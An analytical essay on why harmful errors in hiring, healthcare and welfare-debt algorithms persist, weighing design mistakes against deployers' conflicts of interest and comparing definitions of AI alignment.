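A deployer that knows about an error may still not fix it. Suppose an employer's résumé screener misreads a common foreign qualification and wrongly rejects 1,000 people a year. Each loses $5,000 on average, mostly in wages before they find other work. The employer loses $20 per wrongful rejection because it has to search slightly longer for good candidates. Fixing the software would cost $100,000.

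Suppose an error in hiring software wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants a year, costing the applicants $5 million and the employer $20,000. If the repair costs $100,000, the employer is better off doing nothing unless it expects to use the software for more than five years. If each wrongful rejection cost the employer $300 instead of $20, it would lose $300,000 a year and would fix the error right away, even though the applicants' losses would be the same.

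More generally, say an error affects *n* people a year, costing each of them *h* and costing the deployer *c* per person, and that the repair costs *R*. Counting one year's losses, the deployer gains from the repair only if

*n* × *c* > *R*,

while the deployer and the affected people together gain if

*n* × (*h* + *c*) > *R*.

An error is likely to survive when *R* falls between those two amounts, $20,000 and $5.02 million in the example. The repair could cost 50 times as much and still be worthwhile for everyone combined.

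The $5 million may overstate the harm, because another applicant probably got each job. If those people gained $4,000 each from being hired, the net loss to applicants would be $1 million, still ten times the cost of the repair.

Over time, selective repair can make a tool's errors one-sided. Suppose a new screener has 20 errors, ten that mainly hurt the employer and ten that mainly hurt applicants. The employer gradually finds and fixes the ten that cost it money, so after a few years only the ten that hurt applicants remain. The designers' mistakes were evenly balanced, but an outsider who examines the screener at that point could easily conclude that someone designed it to hurt applicants. Each remaining error began as design misalignment and persists because of a conflict of interest.

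### Do providers want to fix their systems?

Kulynych and colleagues complained that much of the research on fair algorithms assumes a provider that cares about the people it affects. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) develop that objection in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*. They think a company needs both the incentive and the means to reduce the harm it causes, and often lacks one or the other.

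Overdorf and colleagues illustrate a missing incentive with Waze, a navigation app owned by Google that reportedly sent drivers down residential streets unsuited to heavy traffic. Residents suffered whether or not they used the app, and Waze had no explicit way of hearing from those who didn't. A rejected job applicant is in a similar position, since the vendor's customer is the employer. They illustrate missing means with the game Pokémon Go, which placed fewer creatures in rural areas and majority-Black neighbourhoods because of gaps in its map data. Its maker, Niantic, tried to fix this but found it difficult. Companies tend to have the data that was easiest to collect, which may not include what they need to know about the people they are harming.

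Overdorf and colleagues also criticise AI safety researchers for describing such harms as accidents caused by a wrong objective function or poor data. That description rules out the possibility that a company chose a harmful objective on purpose, and it gives a dishonest company an excuse. If the objective is harmful, making the system fair may achieve little. For example, a credit-scoring tool that distributes subprime loans evenly between groups may still leave many borrowers in each group worse off.

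This short position paper relies largely on press reports, so it shows that the two assumptions can fail but not how often. It also emphasizes cases of bad faith, but the employer in the repair example could sincerely want a fair screener and still prefer to spend $100,000 on something else. Fairness only has to compete with the company's other goals for the assumption about incentives to fail. Overdorf and colleagues conclude that affected people need technologies they can use from outside the system to defend themselves.

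### A health tool that predicted costs

Selective labels can't explain every lasting error. For the healthcare tool that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs, the evidence of error was in hospital records. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had unusually good access to that evidence for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They could see the tool's inputs, its predictions, what it was trained to predict and what later happened to the patients.

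Health systems used the tool to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, commercial tools of this kind were applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and the software prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

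Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with equal scores. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. In the simulation, this raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

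The tool did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A tool that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs, and anyone who checked its predictions against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

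Doctors' choices only slightly raised the share of enrolled patients who were Black, from the 18.3 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores to 19.2 per cent. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

The researchers then trained three models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They measured how much of the hospital's total costs and illness the 3 per cent of patients ranked highest by each model accounted for.

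| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. They then worked with the company to test a target that combined health with costs, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This was a test on the company's data, and the researchers and the company were still working towards a version for release when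 the study came out.

### Was cost a mistake or the aim?

The manufacturer seems to have made a mistake, since the tool's stated goal was to find people with complex health needs and the company helped to correct the error. But the programmes were also meant, at least in part, to save money, so a buyer might have been happy with a tool that found expensive patients. This manufacturer was not unusual. The Society of Actuaries compared the accuracy of the ten most widely used tools of this kind by how well they predicted costs. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar tools.

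Total cost was probably the wrong target even for a buyer that cared only about money. Such a buyer would have wanted the programme to reach patients with high *avoidable* costs, because the programme can prevent some emergency visits but can do little about the price of routine treatment. In the experiment with three targets, the model trained on total costs was worse at finding those patients than the model trained on avoidable costs. Switching to avoidable costs would also have raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent.

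A third model, which predicted illness, would have raised the share to 26.7 per cent but found fewer avoidable costs, so a buyer that only wanted to save money would have had a reason to stop at the second. By this measure, a little over half of the gap between the first and third models was a mistake from everyone's standpoint, and the rest reflects a conflict between saving money and treating the sickest. The split is approximate, since it comes from one hospital and a programme may not be able to prevent the costs classed as avoidable.

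The first part of the error survived because the buyers' losses from it were modest and a vendor that switched to predicting avoidable costs would have scored worse on the industry's usual test. The repair seems to have been fairly easy, as it needed no new data or statistical technique. But no one had a reason to compare the scores with patients' health until academics did so, and they helped with the correction without pay.

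### Robodebt after the warnings

Companies rarely have to publish what they knew about an error and when they knew it, but governments sometimes do. Australia's Robodebt scheme was a debt-recovery system for welfare payments, not a credit, hiring or sentencing tool, but the public inquiry into it, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), left an unusually full record of how officials responded to warnings.

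The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. Suppose Tom earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost his job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits from January to June. Averaging gave him an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so he appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights he was out of work. The scheme treated him as owing the government money unless he could prove otherwise.

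According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, designed the scheme. In late 2014, before it began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a policy adviser warned that the debts might be wrong. A document sent to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the following month said no change was needed and did not mention averaging.

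A tribunal that reviews government decisions later repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The department did not appeal, and an appeal would have made the cases public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read an important 2017 ruling. Neilson (2023) writes in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that lawyers at the Department of Social Services sought advice to justify averaging in September 2017, while people were questioning whether it was lawful. The government ended the practice only after its Solicitor-General advised against it in September 2019.

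Robodebt's designers had a stronger reason to leave the error uncorrected than the employer with the faulty screener, because each wrong debt brought in money. In the formula for repairs, *c* would be negative. A correction would also have undone much of the saving that justified the scheme. Before Robodebt, compliance officers usually tried to get the missing information from the person or a third party, such as an employer, and averaged income only as a last resort. Automation removed that search. The plan put to ministers was for 866,857 checks and savings of about A$1 billion, which would hardly have been possible if staff had to investigate each case.

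The government did eventually pay. In 2026 the Federal Court approved a settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from an earlier one. The Attorney-General's Department's *Questions without notice* records Australia's Attorney-General telling parliament that the scheme had cost taxpayers more than A$1 billion. But the larger settlement came more than six years after the scheme ended, and under a different government.

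### Is neglect the same as intent?

One could object that leaving an error in place is different from wanting it. Most people would judge an official more harshly for setting out to charge people money they didn't owe than for never reading a ruling. If that difference matters, it may be misleading to group Robodebt, or the employer who skips a repair, with a bank that seeks out customers who will pay late fees.

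Robodebt provides good evidence for the distinction. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission, including a former minister. It found that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. One of the two had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services about averaging in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, in 2017. The report accepted that two officials who worked on the design honestly saw no difference in principle between automatic averaging and the earlier use of averaging as a last resort. It blamed the 2015 conduct partly on colleagues' "profound ignorance" of welfare law, a rushed timetable and pressure from a superior.

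The commission also quoted Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement in 2021. He wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that it was another matter to prove they knew the scheme was unlawful. He thought a blunder was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. He did not have the thousands of documents that the Royal Commission later made public, but the anti-corruption commission did, and it still found far more maladministration than corruption. Even the two officials it condemned had deceived other officials about the scheme, which does not show that they wanted people like Tom to owe false debts.

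The law recognises recklessness as a state of mind between mistake and intent. For misfeasance in public office, it can be enough that an official was recklessly indifferent to whether an act was lawful and whether it would hurt someone. Lawyers added this claim to the Robodebt case after the Royal Commission, but the case settled, so no court decided whether any official had been reckless. Recklessness is still a better description than mistake or intent of a deployer that suspects an error and prefers not to look into it.

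The objection is strongest when applied to individuals. Knowledge of Robodebt's faults was scattered. Lawyers in one department doubted its legality, while reviewers in another received the tribunal's rulings. An institution can have all the information it needs to recognise an error without any one person putting it together. The Royal Commission recommended that both departments set up systems to bring important rulings to senior officials' attention, which suggests that some of the failure was organisational.

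Classifying the harm doesn't require finding someone who wanted it, though. It may be more useful to ask how the institution treats errors that hurt itself. If it neglects those too, it is probably just badly run. That seems to be the case with OxRec, since the swapped formulas made the probation service's own advice worse. If the institution promptly fixes errors that hurt itself but leaves those that hurt other people, its interests are influencing which errors get corrected, even if every employee means well.

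An employer that doesn't know about its screener's 1,000 wrongful rejections has made a mistake. Once it sees the figures and declines to pay for the repair, it has decided that saving $100,000 matters more to it than the applicants' $5 million loss. It still doesn't want them to suffer, but it now knows that its choice harms them. Robodebt ran for more than two years after its lack of a legal basis was clear. The Federal Court said that if this was not clear in March 2015, it "certainly became clear by 2017".

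The government also treated the two kinds of error differently under Robodebt. The scheme was designed to find mistakes that had cost the government money, and it searched records going back to the 2010–11 tax year. The government made no comparable effort to find the people it was overcharging.

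## How often is each kind of harm the cause?

The cases described so far include clear examples of deployer conflict and design misalignment, but they are not a random sample. OxRec is well documented because an inspectorate investigated it, and Amazon's résumé screener because insiders spoke to a reporter. Showing what usually causes harm would require a representative sample of harms with the cause of each identified, and nobody has one. The closest substitutes are databases of AI incidents and a few academic reviews of tools.

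### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects media reports of harm, or near harm, in which an AI system played a part. Language models now classify these incidents using MIT researchers' scheme for the causes of AI risks. An incident is "intentional" if the report presents the harm as an expected result of pursuing a goal, and "unintentional" if it presents the harm as unexpected.

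A summary page of the AI Incident Database lists 988 coded incidents, of which 560 (57 per cent) are unintentional, 416 (42 per cent) intentional and 12 neither. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a larger version of the database, with 1,600 incidents. It reports that about half of these are intentional and that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

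"Intentional" covers much more than deployer conflict, so the apparent tie doesn't show that the two kinds of harm are equally common. For example, a criminal who clones a voice to defraud a pensioner causes an intentional incident that has nothing to do with a bank, employer or court. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, and the most common purpose is making deepfake videos.

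The same overall share of intentional incidents can come from very different shares within each group, as some invented figures show. Suppose half of the 1,600 incidents are intentional and 800 of the 1,600 involve generated media. If 90 per cent of the generated-media incidents are intentional (720), only 80 of the other 800 are, or 10 per cent. If 60 per cent of the generated-media incidents are intentional, the figure for the rest is 40 per cent.

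Visitors can filter the tracker's charts by purpose and intent, but the published findings don't give separate figures for credit, hiring and sentencing tools. Many incidents involving these tools fall into two broader groups. The first is unfair discrimination, which accounts for 115 of the 988 incidents. The second is incidents that would be "high risk" under the EU's AI Act, which make up 26 per cent of the larger version and also involve uses such as exam marking and border control.

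### Reading intentions from news reports

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how well eight language models classified ten incidents. Two human reviewers classified each incident separately and then agreed on an answer. On the questions about cause, every model matched the agreed answers more often than the reviewers had matched each other.

The agreement is encouraging, although ten incidents is a small sample. But the reviewers and the models could use only the submitted reports, so they could agree even if those reports were wrong about what people intended. They also had to choose a single category for each question, and the definition doesn't specify whose goal counts, so a case where an employer knowingly keeps a vendor's faulty screener to save money could fit either category.

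A database entry may not separate the causes of harm, even when the evidence is good. The inspectorate's report on OxRec explained exactly how the probation service had swapped two formulas. But the OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm*, an incident monitor entry whose reasoning is machine-written, attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction or misuse".

### A study that found misalignment nearly everywhere

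De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, looked for causes more directly. They asked 202 workers and 197 developers which traits an AI system should have for particular tasks, for instance whether it should be fast or explainable. They then used a language model to judge, from news reports of 214 workplace incidents, whether each system had shown the opposite of a trait the workers wanted, and whether the incident would still have happened if it hadn't.

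By this test, misalignment caused 179 of the incidents, or 84 per cent. The researchers attributed about three-quarters of the misaligned tasks, and 79 per cent of those in human resources, to developers' design choices.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem against the claim that conflicts of interest are the usual cause. The researchers judged each tool by what the people using it wanted, which in hiring means the human resources staff, not the applicants. They also blamed developers when a system had a trait that the surveyed developers preferred and workers did not. Such a system did what developers would have wanted, so its fault was not design misalignment in the sense of an unintended result. The surveyed developers also may not have built any of the systems in the incidents.

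De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues give the example of the software that managed Amazon's Flex delivery drivers. It dismissed drivers largely on measures of punctuality, even if traffic or bad weather had delayed them. The researchers count this as misalignment because human resources workers wanted a more explainable system. But they also quote an engineer who said Amazon considered Flex a great success "whose benefits far outweigh the collateral damage". If that was the company's view, it knew about the harm and accepted it, which is deployer conflict.

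### Tools that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that critics of AI too often assume that the products work. They started from a repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the product was supposedly based on AI or data and its failure caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four groups:

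- **Impossible tasks.** Predicting crime would require accurate records of when and where crimes happen, which the police do not have.
- **Engineering failures.** Idaho built a formula to limit disabled people's care budgets after discarding two-thirds of its records because of errors.
- **Failures after release.** Police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches.
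- **Failures of communication.** Vendors exaggerated what their products could do.

The collection shows that many tools are broken and that they fail in many ways. It can't show what share of harmful tools are broken, because Raji and colleagues picked only cases of failure. Dividing 283 by 800 wouldn't give that share either, because they also removed cases that didn't involve AI or data.

Some of the failures may also have suited the deployer. After journalists found cheating in an English test that some applicants for British visas took, the testing company used voice recognition to look for impostors. It labelled 97 per cent of the tests suspicious. The Home Office began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the results, and 3,600 of the 12,500 people who appealed won. Raji and colleagues call this a design failure because the system gave much more weight to finding cheats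 than to protecting innocent people. If the Home Office wanted that balance, the design served its interests.

### Seven flaws in eight tools

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) studied tools that use machine learning to predict a person's future and decide what happens to them. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, including the top 100 New York Times search results for "algorithm", and found 47 possible examples. They examined eight closely, including COMPAS, Upstart (an online lender) and HireVue (a hiring platform).

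Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting a higher bail for a risky defendant can itself make reoffending more likely |
| The target differs from the real goal | A sales figure leaves out whether someone is polite to customers |
| The training data do not match the people judged | In some places that use one pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
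| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two facts about each defendant did almost as well as COMPAS with 137 |
| Accuracy differs between groups | COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants |
| People cannot easily challenge the result | Hearing appeals takes staff, which reduces the savings from automation |
| People adapt to the tool | If a tool for issuing driving licences favoured rich areas, families might move there |

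Several of these flaws would frustrate a deployer that wanted good decisions. A court, for example, gains nothing from training data that don't fit its defendants. The lack of an appeals process is different because it saves the deployer money. The flaw about targets covers both kinds of harm. Wang and colleagues say that a developer may have failed to spell out its goal, or may have a goal that society doesn't share. In their example of the second case, police want to issue more speeding tickets when the public wants safer roads. Finding this flaw in a tool therefore doesn't identify the cause of the harm.

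The eight tools are not a representative sample. Wang and colleagues chose them because they were consequential, widespread, well documented and still in use. The last condition excludes tools that deployers abandoned because they worked badly, so the sample may overrepresent tools whose flaws deployers tolerate.

### Narayanan's three root causes

Narayanan, a co-author of that study, later asked why algorithmic harms persist. Among dozens of publicized cases, he finds surprisingly few that can be understood as discrimination and were adequately remedied on that basis. His examples of at least partial success include Amazon's résumé screener and a British police tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He thinks companies and governments have generally been willing to fix such problems, but only because of public scrutiny and legal pressure. That explanation fits Amazon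 poorly, since the company disbanded its team more than a year before Reuters reported the story.

He traces the remaining cases to three root causes. One is a *broken institution*, and unequal error rates are only a symptom of it. Even if COMPAS made as many mistakes about white defendants as about Black defendants, courts that relied on it before trial would still jail people for crimes they had not committed.

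Another is *missing procedural protections*, such as explanations and appeals. Narayanan says that vendors often promise full automation but, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring a human decision. A Dutch system wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often based on incorrect data, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021.

The third is *political disagreement*. In 2016 Amazon used data on cost and efficiency to choose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery, and white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in the chosen neighbourhoods. Narayanan considers this unjust, but he thinks democratic politics, not scholarship, has to settle how far a company must make up for a country's history of racial inequality.

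These explanations support the claim about conflicts of interest more than Raji and colleagues' cases do. A deployer that leaves out appeals saves money but harms the people it wrongly accuses, and Amazon's delivery map seems to have done what the company wanted. Harm from a broken institution is harder to classify because it might continue without any software.

However, Narayanan does not say how many cases have each root cause, and he is explaining harms that *lasted*. Deployers have a reason to fix errors that hurt them, so conflicts of interest will be more common among lasting harms than among harms in general. He could be right about why harms persist even if most harms begin as mistakes.

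### The harms that nobody reports

A harm reaches a public database only if someone notices it, recognises that AI was involved, records it and reports it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes these six steps as a funnel. If half of the harms at each step got through, only one in 64 would reach the database. Sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers who have resources and complain loudly is the most likely to get through, and slow, widespread harm to marginalised people is the least likely.

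Ruth's rejection would almost certainly go unrecorded, since she may not know that a tool scored her. A software fault that rejected every applicant from one town would be much easier to notice.

Suppose conflicts of interest cause 900 harms and design errors cause 100. If the database records 1 per cent of the conflicts and 20 per cent of the errors, it will contain nine conflicts and 20 errors. Errors would make up 69 per cent of the database but only 10 per cent of the harms. The database could also overstate the share of conflicts, because journalists are more likely to report that a company exploited its customers than that it quietly corrected a bug.

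*Quantifying Automation Risk* offers a way to measure this uncertainty, using a method from the economist Charles Manski. If *s* is the share of recorded harms that are intentional and *u* is the fraction of all harms that go unrecorded, the true intentional share must lie between

(1 − *u*) × *s* and (1 − *u*) × *s* + *u*.

With *s* at one half and nine in ten harms unrecorded, the true share could be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent.

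Even a recorded case may lack the facts needed to judge intent. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents and grouped job applicants with other people who encounter AI only because they are trying to do something else. In 32 per cent of the incidents that harmed this group, the developer could not be identified.

Companies' own disclosures do little to fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with companies' filings to US investors. The companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of those 1,901 incidents. Their filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society such as disinformation. Investors want to know about risks to the company, so filings are a poorer source on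 harms that don't cost it money.

### What a decisive study would record

A better study would start from a random sample of decisions instead of from scandals. The sample would come from the records of lenders, employers and courts, and would include people the tools had rejected. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends working with deployers to get their private audit data, and recording failures that someone caught in time.

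For each tool, the researchers would need the vendor's and deployer's stated aims from before its launch, as well as the target and threshold and the reasons for choosing them. They would also need to know when anyone discovered an error, what a repair would have cost and what the deployer did next. A bank might not record a discreditable aim, but its response to evidence of harm would help reveal one. Lenders would also have to approve a random sample of the applicants they would normally reject, despite the cost.

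The researchers could then extend De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues' test by asking two questions about each harm.

| Would it have happened if the tool had worked as its designers intended? | Would it have happened if the deployer had given the person's interests full weight? | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Design misalignment |
| Yes | No | Deployer conflict |
| No | No | Both together |
| Yes | Yes | Something else, or either cause alone was enough |

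A fault that the employer knows about but won't pay to fix belongs in the third row. The results should count both tools and people.

Such a study might still not identify one main cause. Suppose that of 100 harms, 20 came from design misalignment alone, 30 from deployer conflict of interest alone and 50 from both. Misalignment would have helped cause 70 and conflict of interest 80, so each would have contributed to most of the harms.

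## Are harms from a conflict of interest alignment failures?

Even if a good study found that conflicts of interest cause most of the harm, people could still disagree about whether to call that harm an alignment failure. Researchers define "alignment" in several ways, which differ mainly in whose wishes or welfare a system has to match.

For example, the van owner has a 0.70 chance of repaying. At that probability, the lender would most like to sell her the loan with collateral, then to refuse her, and last to make the unsecured loan. She ranks the three options in the opposite order.

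*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) quotes a loose definition by Askell and colleagues, in which alignment is roughly how much two agents' rankings of outcomes overlap. If a tool follows the lender's ranking, its ranking matches the lender's on every pair of options and the van owner's on none.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021), proposed a deliberately narrow definition of alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Researchers often call this intent alignment.

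Under this definition, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it fails. Christiano's example is an assistant who mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to get what the person wanted. Similarly, suppose a bank puts an AI agent in charge of lending and wants it to maximise long-run profit. The agent wrongly believes that the bank wants as few defaults as possible, so it turns away profitable customers. Learning more about the bank would make the agent a better assistant without making it more aligned.

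Because the operator's wishes set the standard, an AI agent that sold the van owner the harmful loan would be aligned if the bank wanted it to do so. Christiano doesn't discuss lenders, but he deliberately excludes from alignment the problem of working out the right thing to do. He argues that a broader definition would bring in problems that are much less urgent and probably need completely different techniques. He also thinks the narrow problem needs its own term to distinguish it from problems such as understanding what people want.

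Christiano says a broader definition would be defensible, and that he has no strong opinion about whether "alignment" is the right word for the narrow problem. His point about urgency reflects his concern with powerful AI systems and won't persuade someone mainly concerned with people losing loans and jobs now. His point about techniques applies better to lending. Research on an AI system's motives would not help the van owner, because the lender's tool already serves the lender well.

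However, this definition also excludes many design errors. A traditional scorecard adds up points and isn't trying to do anything. Christiano says alignment becomes hard to talk about for systems with very low capabilities. He also warns against treating the objective a system was optimised for as its motive. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but people don't generally try to have as many children as possible.

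So by Christiano's definition, the swapped formulas in OxRec were not an alignment failure either. Someone who wants the term to cover design misalignment but not deployer conflict needs a different definition.

### Human agents and artificial ones

Christiano had earlier called his subject "the AI control problem", a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 13*, Bostrom divides this into two principal–agent problems. The familiar one is how a sponsor can get an employee to fulfil the sponsor's wishes, and the newer one is how a developer can get an AI system to fulfil the developer's. Christiano's definition is close to the newer problem.

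Some harms from scoring tools are cases of the familiar problem, in which someone fails the party they are supposed to serve. The British lender's examiners pursued short-run results when the lender wanted long-run profit. A vendor that sells an employer a useless hiring tool fails the employer. If Evans and Koulish are right about the law, ICE failed the public when its leaders removed the option to recommend release.

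The van owner's case doesn't fit either of Bostrom's problems. She didn't hire the lender or build the tool, so neither was acting for her. The harm to her is therefore an alignment failure only if a system can be misaligned with someone who never delegated anything to it.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects other people. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

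Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference with two imaginary developers. Ted builds a résumé screener and leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias. But the software infers race from names, addresses and colleges, and repeats the bias in the training data. They call this a failure of direct alignment, because Ted got the result he was trying to prevent.

Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network, and its goal is to keep users engaged. He finds out that it is making politics much more polarised and keeps running it anyway. This is a failure of social alignment, since the system achieved the goal he gave it at other people's expense.

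Ted's screener arguably fails at both direct and social alignment, since social alignment is supposed to account for externalities such as unfair discrimination. Design misalignment can therefore be a failure of both kinds, whereas deployer conflict can only be a failure of social alignment.

They also describe a second version of Mark who is dismayed to learn about the polarisation. Here they treat the harm as a side effect of giving the system too narrow a goal, which is a problem of direct alignment. The software and its effect on politics are the same in both versions, and only Mark's reaction differs.

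Similarly, if an employer discovers that its screening tool wrongly rejects applicants but declines to pay for a fix, a failure of direct alignment becomes purely a failure of social alignment.

Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, though they note that these could be different parties. When a vendor and an employer want different things, a tool can be directly aligned with one but not the other.

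### Does every harmful refusal fail society?

Under social alignment, not every harm to an applicant is a failure. Korinek and Balwit start from an ideal in which a *social welfare function* scores every possible outcome. In a simple version, the score is the sum of everyone's gains and losses. By that measure, either loan to the van owner is better than refusing her, because each leaves her and the lender a combined $150 better off. Refusing her is therefore a failure, but selling her the loan with collateral is not, even though she expects to lose $400 on it.

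Another version, named after the philosopher John Rawls, scores an outcome by how well the worst-off person does. If that person is the van owner, the scores match her own ranking, which puts the loan with collateral last. The two versions can also disagree about whether to refuse her. If her chance of repaying were 0.60, she would expect to gain $100 from the unsecured loan and the lender would expect to lose $600. Adding these up would favour refusing her, but the Rawlsian version would favour the loan.

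Korinek and Balwit think this ideal is unattainable because members of society disagree about how to rank many outcomes. They cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method can combine individual rankings into a complete and rational ranking for society, unless one person dictates it. They say that in practice, a system violates social alignment only if it makes a choice that society generally agrees is worse than an alternative.

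This leaves institutions considerable freedom. For example, a company's AI system can take customers from a competitor and still be socially aligned, because society accepts competition that benefits consumers and stays within the law. Refusing a loan that would lose money on average seems similar, since most people would probably accept it. But few people would accept charging members of one race a higher price. Korinek and Balwit also object to systems that manipulate consumers into buying things on false pretexts, which would cover a lender that misled the van owner about the loan with collateral.

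A lender can therefore act against an applicant's interests and still be directly and socially aligned. This fits the common view that not every disappointing refusal is an injustice. But it makes social alignment depend on what people already agree about. Many people have never considered whether employers should be allowed to score candidates on how they pop a virtual balloon, so it is hard to say that the practice violates a social preference.

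### Agent, user, developer and society

Gabriel and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, consider four parties: the AI agent, its user, its developer and society. They call a system misaligned if it *disproportionately* favours one party at another's expense. They list six such cases, in which a system favours the agent or the developer over the user or society, the user over society, or society over the user. They also call a system misaligned if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone.

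They wrote this scheme for AI assistants, but they say misalignment has already occurred in mortgage lending, employment and criminal justice. A bank that licenses a scoring tool is its user, and a bank whose own staff built the tool is also its developer. The van owner belongs to society, which explicitly includes people who don't use the system. She may type her details into the lender's app, but the lender isn't using the tool on her behalf.

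If refusing her is a failure, it favours the user at society's expense. A vendor that sells an employer a useless hiring tool favours the developer at the user's expense. OxRec's swapped formulas harmed people without helping the probation service or the tool's developers. The scheme therefore covers both deployer conflict and design misalignment, and it distinguishes them better than a single broad definition would.

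However, the scheme puts rejected applicants in the same group as people who benefit from their rejection. If a hiring tool favours an applicant who used the same language model as the employer, that applicant may get a job at the expense of an equally good candidate. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that society contains many groups, but their list doesn't include systems that favour one member of society over another.

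The answer also depends on what "disproportionately" means. Gabriel and colleagues would judge what is proportionate by principles that come out of fair public deliberation, including principles about people's rights, rather than by simply adding up gains and losses. Such a process would probably let lenders refuse loans they expect to lose money on. A rule that forced them to make those loans could even count as favouring society too much over the user, who in this case is the lender. People seem less likely to approve of a lender selling a harmful loan to a borrower who can't see the lender's estimate of her risk.

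These verdicts are close to Korinek and Balwit's, but they use a different standard. Gabriel and colleagues ask what people would endorse after a fair discussion, not what they already agree on, so a new practice could be misaligned before the public has formed a view of it. But nobody has held such a discussion about most credit and hiring tools, so any verdict on them involves guessing its result.

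### Objectives, information and principals

In his introductory textbook *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2025) defines the problem by how it arises, without specifying the right values. In his 2026 paper, he says that when a person delegates a task to an AI system, a value alignment problem arises if the system's objective function differs from the true objective of the principal or principals, or if the principal and the system have different information.

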